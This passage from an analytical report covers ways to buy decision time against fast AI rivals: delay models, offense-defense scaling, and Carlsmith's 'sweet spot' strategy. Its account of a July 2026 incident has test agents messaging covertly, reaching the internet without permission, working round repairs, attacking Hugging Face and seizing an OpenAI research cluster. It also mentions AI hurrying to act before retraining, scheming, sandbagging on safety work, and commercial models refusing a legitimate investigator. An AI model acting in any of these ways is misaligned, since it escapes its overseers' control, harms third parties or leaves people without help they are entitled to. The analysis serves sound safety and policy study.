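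Armies could test their own reviewers fairly cheaply. Airports already insert false images of weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice them. Armies could do the same with wrong targets in an exercise, giving some officers 20 seconds to review each target and others ten minutes. If the officers with ten minutes caught no more mistakes, they would need better information or more freedom to reject targets before they needed more time.

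## Whether rival AI systems can close the window again

People can use extra time well and still lose it to a rival AI that gets faster, finds a way round the delay or attacks before the defences are ready. How long the gains last depends largely on what caused the delay.

### Delays that a faster rival cannot shorten

The simplest objection to buying time is that AI keeps getting faster and people do not, so every decision window will eventually close. This is true of delays that consist of difficult work. In the UK AI Security Institute's network test, the same defences held for a median of 15.4 hours against one model, almost two thirds less than against the model before it. If each of the next two models improved by as much, the median would fall to about 5.6 hours and then to 2.

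Delays that come from physics, logistics or law last longer, because a rival AI system has to find a way round them and can't shorten them by computing faster.

| Source of the delay | Example | How a rival could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | A missile's 30-minute flight | Fire from a submarine closer to the target |
| Logistics | Building a data centre | Take over one that somebody else has built |
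| Law | A bank's hold on large transfers | Deceive or pressure someone who can waive it |
| Difficulty | Finding a flaw in hardened software | Work faster |

A fast rival can also afford routes that would be too laborious for a slow one. If each route has its own fixed delay F and its own amount of work M, an attacker with speed s will take the quickest:

T = the smallest of F₁ + M₁/s, F₂ + M₂/s and so on

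The bank in the earlier example holds large transfers for 12 hours. An attacker needs 60 hours of work to set up a fraud, and the bank needs 10 hours to detect, confirm and block it. Suppose the bank also releases emergency payments after half an hour, and that faking a convincing emergency takes 200 hours of work.

| Rival's speed (s) | Time by the normal route | Time by the emergency route | Bank's decision window |
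|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 hours | 200.5 hours | 62 hours |
| 10 | 18 hours | 20.5 hours | 8 hours |
| 20 | 15 hours | 10.5 hours | 0.5 hours |
| 100 | 12.6 hours | 2.5 hours | −7.5 hours |

Once the attacker is more than about 12 times as fast as today, the emergency route is quicker, so the 12-hour hold gives no protection and doubling it to 24 hours would not help. Holding emergency payments for 12 hours too would give the bank a 2.6-hour window against the fastest attacker in the table, but customers with real emergencies would have to wait.

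Defenders can add such delays on purpose. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) lists human approval for risky actions, slower data transfers and account lock-outs as examples. It also points out that many tactics on both sides are already so fast that AI may not speed them up much, and that attackers often go slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

Even so, a modest loss of relative speed can do a lot of harm. Suppose an intruder has to pass ten defences, each with a 50% chance of catching it, so that one attack in 1,024 succeeds. If the intruder becomes twice as fast, each defence has half as long to detect it and catches only about 29% of attacks. One attack in 32 then succeeds, and the defender would need 20 defences to get back to one in 1,024. In the model in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a defender can likewise make up for lost speed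 by adding defences in proportion, but without them, even a small loss of speed is as bad as a huge increase in the number of attacks.

### How fast people noticed the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged unauthorised messages between 8 and 13 July, about 700 of which joined the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. The other dates in the table come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), except 27 June, which comes from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

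| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first unauthorised message for others | – |
| Late May | Agents reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team saw this and the messages |
| 27 June | Unauthorised activity continued | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff let the test run on |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity knocked out an internal system | OpenAI opened a security incident |
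| 8 July | Agents began exchanging messages again | OpenAI had rebuilt the system and resumed testing |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face began | – |
| 12–13 July | The attack wound down as many agents' runs ended | – |
| 16 July | Other agents were attacking OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | Agents gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | A new alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
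| 20–21 July | – | OpenAI linked its tests to the attack and said so publicly |

The agents' speed explains only part of what went wrong. Sixty days passed between the first unauthorised message and the attack. An OpenAI team saw warning signs about six weeks before the attack, and the June alert came two weeks before it. The signs were therefore detected early enough, but nobody worked out what they meant and told the people who could act. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July security incident did not know about the earlier messages or understand their significance.

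Once testing resumed, there was much less time to act. The attack began less than three days after the agents started exchanging messages again. OpenAI's next alert came eight days after the attack began, so its window had already closed, however quickly it could have verified the alert and responded.

Hugging Face had no such history of warnings but noticed the attack within five days of the first intrusion. It ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Many agents had stopped on 12 July anyway, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why.

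OpenAI's repairs in early July hindered the agents but did not stop them, and they had found a way round the repairs by the day the rebuilt system was running. A compulsory pause would have been harder to get round. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI will now alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and pause the work automatically if nobody resolves it. Such a rule could have stopped the test on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. But staff looked at that day's alert and decided that the test could continue, so they might also have marked the problem as resolved.

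The agents were trying to pass a test and left plenty of signs. An AI that wanted to stay hidden might give people much less notice.

### Whether more investment favours attack or defence

Another objection is that AI strengthens attackers more than defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that as both sides invest more, the investment may favour the attacker at first and the defender later.

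In their model of software, a program contains N flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random and the defender finds D. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the attacker can expect to have

A × (N − D)/N

useful flaws. When both sides search only a little, they rarely find the same ones, and more searching gives the attacker more to use. Once each side has found half the flaws, further searching mostly leads the attacker to flaws that the defender already knows about.

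In the model, a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, but repairs can take a long time, as they have in 2026. If the defender repairs only a share r of the flaws it finds, the attacker has A × (N − rD)/N useful flaws. The table shows the results for a program with 100 flaws when both sides find the same number.

| Flaws each side finds | Useful to the attacker if the defender repairs all it finds | If it repairs 80% | If it repairs 50% |
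|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.2 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 21 | 22.8 | 25.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 37.5 |
| 70 | 21 | 30.8 | 45.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 25.2 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

If a defender repairs every flaw it finds, the attacker's advantage grows until search tools are halfway to finding every flaw, then shrinks and disappears. Every improvement in search tools helps the attacker if the defender repairs only half of the flaws it finds, or fewer.

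By this measure, most organisations are badly placed. Verizon found that they had fully repaired only about a quarter of the critical flaws that attackers were known to exploit. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly argues that organisations that lag behind in security can benefit from the later advantage for defenders only if they pay for defence.

Well-staffed software makers such as Mozilla seem closer to the turning point. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted that after the July incident, the maker of the internal system that the agents had exploited published release notes crediting OpenAI with finding eight flaws. Duplicate findings are also rising in Anthropic's public ledger of open-source flaws, which suggests that different searchers are finding the same flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe show that such overlap favours the defender, but their model assumes that nobody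 adds new flaws, and AI now writes a great deal of new code. Defenders will gain the long-run advantage only if they remove flaws faster than human and AI programmers create them.

The same pattern can appear outside software. A small army spread along a long border leaves gaps for an invader, while a large enough one can hold every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe identify four conditions that together are enough to produce it:

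- The defender wins wherever it has full coverage.
- With enough investment, it can fully cover every point.
- With less investment, it leaves gaps that the attacker can use.
- The attacker succeeds overall only by getting through somewhere.

Missile defence probably fails the condition about covering every point. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying its target and the defender fires one at each incoming missile, on average two of ten missiles get through, or 200 of 1,000. Adding interceptors doesn't close every gap, because they would get in one another's way. More missiles therefore get through as both sides build more, so a missile shield is a poor way to buy time in a nuclear crisis.

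Biology may favour attackers too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of an AI that excels at predicting proteins but may still not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker AI helped create. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity, and warns that AI built for defence may also speed up attacks.

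The balance also differs between organisations and can be defined in several ways, including by the cost of an attack and the damage it does. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) concludes that working out which side is ahead is probably less useful than shifting the balance towards defence. For software, the calculation above suggests that faster repairs would do this.

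### Who gains more from an extra hour

Delay gives both sides time. If a rival's AI works ten times as fast as the defender's staff, each extra day lets the rival do as much work as the staff would do in ten. The defender might then do better to settle matters quickly.

That reasoning fails when the rival has little left to do. A missile in its silo becomes no more dangerous if both sides wait another hour, but officers checking a warning may learn in that hour that it was false. The reasoning also fails when the defender can finish a job that ends the contest. Suppose a company needs three days to install a patch that closes the only way into its network. A rival working at ten times human speed can do the 20 days of human work needed to prepare an attack in two days, and break in before the patch is installed. If a compulsory hold keeps the rival out until day four, the patch is in place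 first and the extra preparation doesn't help. If the patch took five days, the same hold would only give the rival longer to prepare.

Defenders benefit most from time that attackers can't also use. For example, researchers usually give a software maker 90 days to work on a repair before they publish a flaw, and most attackers don't know the flaw exists during that time. This advantage shrinks as AI makes it easier for attackers to find the flaw on their own.

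Waiting can also be risky for an intruder. If a network's defenders have a 5% chance of noticing an intruder in any hour, they have about a 95% chance of noticing it within 60 hours. If the intruder finishes the same work in six hours, that chance falls to about 26%, unless working faster makes it more conspicuous. A good alarm system is therefore more effective against a slow rival than a fast one.

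In AI development, the balance between capability and alignment research is probably unfavourable at present. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* presents evidence that automated research will speed up work on capabilities, including dangerous ones such as cyberattacks, much more than work on alignment. Suppose AI makes capability research four times as fast and alignment research twice as fast. A year in which both continue unrestricted then produces four years of progress in capabilities and two in alignment, leaving alignment further behind. Delay helps only if it mainly slows capability research, as waiting periods and compute caps are intended to do.

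There may not be much time to do this. Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months, a group of AI agents as misaligned as those in the July incident, but more capable, could take over a large share of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If he is right, protections against that danger would have to be ready by some time between March and September 2027.

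### Striking before the defences are ready

A rival that sees defences going up may decide to attack while it still can. In October 1962, General Taylor argued on these grounds for bombing the Soviet missiles in Cuba before they were ready to fire. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 for a similar reason, before the reactor began operating. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear sites in the early 1960s but did not, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

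Those cases show that governments are tempted to attack when a window is closing, but do not always do so. Suppose a rival values victory at 100 points and peace at 0, and expects to lose 30 points by fighting, whether or not it wins. An attack today has a 40% chance of success, so its expected value is 40 − 30 = 10 points. Once the new defences are ready, the chance falls to 5% and the expected value to −25, so the rival should attack now. But if it expected to lose 50 points by fighting, an attack now would be worth −10, and it would do better to let the opportunity pass.

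The rival's expectations about peace matter as much as its chance of success. A rival that expects a well-defended neighbour to attack or coerce it later may value peace at −20, and would then prefer even an attack worth −10. Governments can reduce this fear by choosing defences that are of little use in an attack, such as spare electrical equipment and repaired software. A missile shield is more alarming, particularly alongside AI that can track the rival's mobile missiles, because a country with both might hope to strike first and survive the response.

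A partial improvement in defence could be worse than none. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage and worst when attackers have a moderate one, because each must then spend heavily to deter the other and the wars that still occur are large. When attackers have a great advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and smaller. A state that starts with weak defences may therefore have to go through the most dangerous stage to reach the safest. Building defences faster would shorten that stage, unless the rival noticed and sped up too.

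The historical cases involved attempts to stop a rival from getting weapons, so they are only indirect evidence about attacks on purely defensive projects. In cyberspace, attackers may hurry simply to use a flaw before it is patched. A criminal who learns that a patch is coming loses little by attacking sooner.

An AI with its own aims might also hurry if it expected its developer to retrain or restrict it. The developer would find it hard to reassure the AI, because it does intend to interfere with those aims. The developer's best response is to put protections in place before training a model that could defeat them, so that the model never has a good opportunity to act.

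### When the tools that buy time are AI too

Many ways of buying time rely on AI to find flaws, sort alarms or summarise intelligence, so depending on them could lead people back into the delegation trap. A common reply is that these tools can be narrower than an AI that makes strategic decisions, and that people can build them before a crisis and check them without a deadline.

Hugging Face's experience supports the case for building tools in advance. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that AI helped the company detect the July attack and then analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, work that would usually have taken days. The company first tried leading commercial models, but they refused to help because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. It then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that it could run on its own computers, and now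 advises other organisations to choose and check such a model before an incident.

Narrowness also helps. An AI that can only isolate a server within limits set by a person has less scope to do harm than one that chooses how to respond to a rival. The tool may have to change quickly, though. If checking a new version takes a month and attackers develop new methods every week, the company must either use an unchecked version or fall behind. Checking at leisure works only when

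time to check a tool < time until the tool is out of date

A tool that searches for old cryptography can meet this condition for years, but one that detects AI attackers may stop meeting it as those attackers improve.

Even unlimited time may not be enough to check some tools. Judging whether a new model is safe is much less clear-cut than checking a proof. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI systems doing safety research could produce convincing but badly wrong safety assessments even if none of them was trying to deceive anyone. Some of the work has no clear standard of success, and people judge it with systematic errors. For example, nobody can directly measure whether an advanced AI would seize power if it could, because giving it the chance would be unsafe.

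More checking does little to catch systematic mistakes. Ten reviewers who each miss a certain kind of error 10% of the time will almost never all miss it if their mistakes are independent, but if they share the same blind spot, they will all miss it 10% of the time. Delegation is therefore easiest to defend for tools whose results people can test against something outside the AI, such as a formal proof, a successful repair or the contents of a ship.

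### A rival that has agreed to nothing

Hotlines, treaties and promises to keep people in charge all depend on the other side having a reason to cooperate, and an AI pursuing its own aims may not have one.

Such an AI still needs computers. In July 2026 the agents' models ran on OpenAI's machines, and the attack on Hugging Face wound down as many of their runs ended, without anyone having to negotiate with the agents. A company that controls the chips can limit how long agents run and how many run at once without their agreement.

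The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests using AI to strengthen this kind of control. Better security would make it harder for an AI to copy itself to other machines or take over computing power. Monitoring built into chips could help people enforce limits on how the chips are used, and other AI systems could watch for unauthorised activity. Carlsmith thinks AI might make large amounts of software secure through formal verification, if attackers do not have too great an advantage.

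A limit on computing strict enough to keep an AI from improving itself could still leave it able to do serious damage. Training a more capable successor takes an enormous number of chips, which an AI would struggle to steal unnoticed, but attacking a network takes few. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost in the UK network test, $1 million of stolen computing would pay for nearly 6,000 attacks.

Control also fails if the AI gets into the systems that enforce it. The agents that gained control of an OpenAI research cluster on 19 July were operating inside the organisation that was meant to contain them. Computing limits hold only if the AI can't reach the means of cutting off the power or the chips. A competing state owns its chips, and nobody outside can switch them off. Limiting its computing would require its consent, export controls or force.

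### Carlsmith's sweet spot

Carlsmith groups what people need into three abilities: making new AI safely, judging how dangerous it is and holding back when necessary. He describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI helps build more capable AI. In the safety loop, AI that is still safe helps improve the three abilities, which lets people use more capable AI safely. His strategy is to keep the safety loop ahead of the capability loop, partly by slowing the capability loop.

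He suggests that the best time to slow down might be a "sweet spot" when AI is strong enough to radically improve those abilities but can't take over, given the protections in place. If people pause earlier, the AI can't help them much, and if they pause later, they have to work with AI that already has the option of taking over. The strategy is to reach the sweet spot, stay in it for as long as possible, and have the AI do a great deal of useful safety work.

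He sees several ways this could fail. There may be no sweet spot, because AI capable enough to be radically helpful may also be capable enough to take over. If there is one, AI development may pass through it too quickly for people to use it, or people may fail to get useful work out of the AI during that time. People may be unable to tell good safety research from bad, and an AI may deliberately do worse on safety work than on other tasks. There may also be too little time or political will.

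If the sweet spot is narrow, Carlsmith suggests widening it with better protections, which AI can help build. He adds that different uses of AI may become possible at different stages, so AI might be able to help governments coordinate before it can do alignment research.

The time that wider protections add depends on the pace of AI research. Suppose the sweet spot covers 12 months of progress at today's pace, and wider protections extend it by another 6. If research becomes four times as fast, AI passes through the original sweet spot in 3 months, and the protections add only six weeks. Slowing research back to today's pace would recover the full 18 months. The protections and the slowdown therefore add much more time together than either does alone.

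Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that AI can begin with experiments, whose results are easier to check than theories, and that these experiments can test and improve methods of checking the harder work. An AI might also be "scheming", or secretly pursuing its own aims. People can try to avoid creating such an AI, detect and prevent the scheming, or get safe work out of the AI despite it, though Carlsmith regards the last option as dangerous and at best temporary. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* is a serious challenge to the plan of starting with experiments, because even with better experiments, people may not know how to combine the results into a sound judgement about a new model.

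It is hard to know when AI has reached the sweet spot. By late 2026 it could find thousands of software flaws and do some alignment research, so it arguably met the first half of the definition. The agents in the July incident were nowhere near taking over, but they broke through protections that OpenAI expected to hold. A developer that plans to slow down at the last safe moment may misjudge when that is. Carlsmith himself thinks people are right to distrust anyone who promises to race until the danger is close and then slow down. Earlier restraint could make later restraint easier, since companies and governments would have had some practice.

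### How the methods compare

In the table, a method works unilaterally if it doesn't need the rival's agreement. AI that only searches, drafts or advises does not count as acting at machine speed.

| Method | Works unilaterally? | Weakens as the rival speeds up? | Needs AI to act at machine tempo? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and patching flaws | Yes | Yes, especially where repairs are slow | No, though people may have only hours to approve a patch |
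| Formal verification | Yes | Very little, if the proof's assumptions hold | No |
| Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike | Yes | Only if the rival learns to find them or cut their communications | No |
| Manual controls and other buffers | Yes | Little, until the reserve runs out | No |
| Automatic holding actions | Yes | Partly; a rival may fake alarms or act before the AI does | Yes, within limits that people set |
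| Watching rivals for early warning | Yes | Yes, if preparations become quicker or harder to see | No; people still have to check the warning |
| Hotlines and incident channels | No | Yes, if events outrun the call | No |
| Minimum time before lethal action | Yes, at a cost against a fast enemy | Yes; waiting becomes more dangerous | No |
| Waiting periods for new AI models | Yes, but the company may lose ground | Partly; research continues with older models | No |
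| Caps on computing for AI research | Partly; a long slowdown needs other countries | Partly; better methods need fewer chips | No, though AI can help with checking |
| Limits on how much one person reviews | Yes | Yes, if the queue grows faster than the staff | No |
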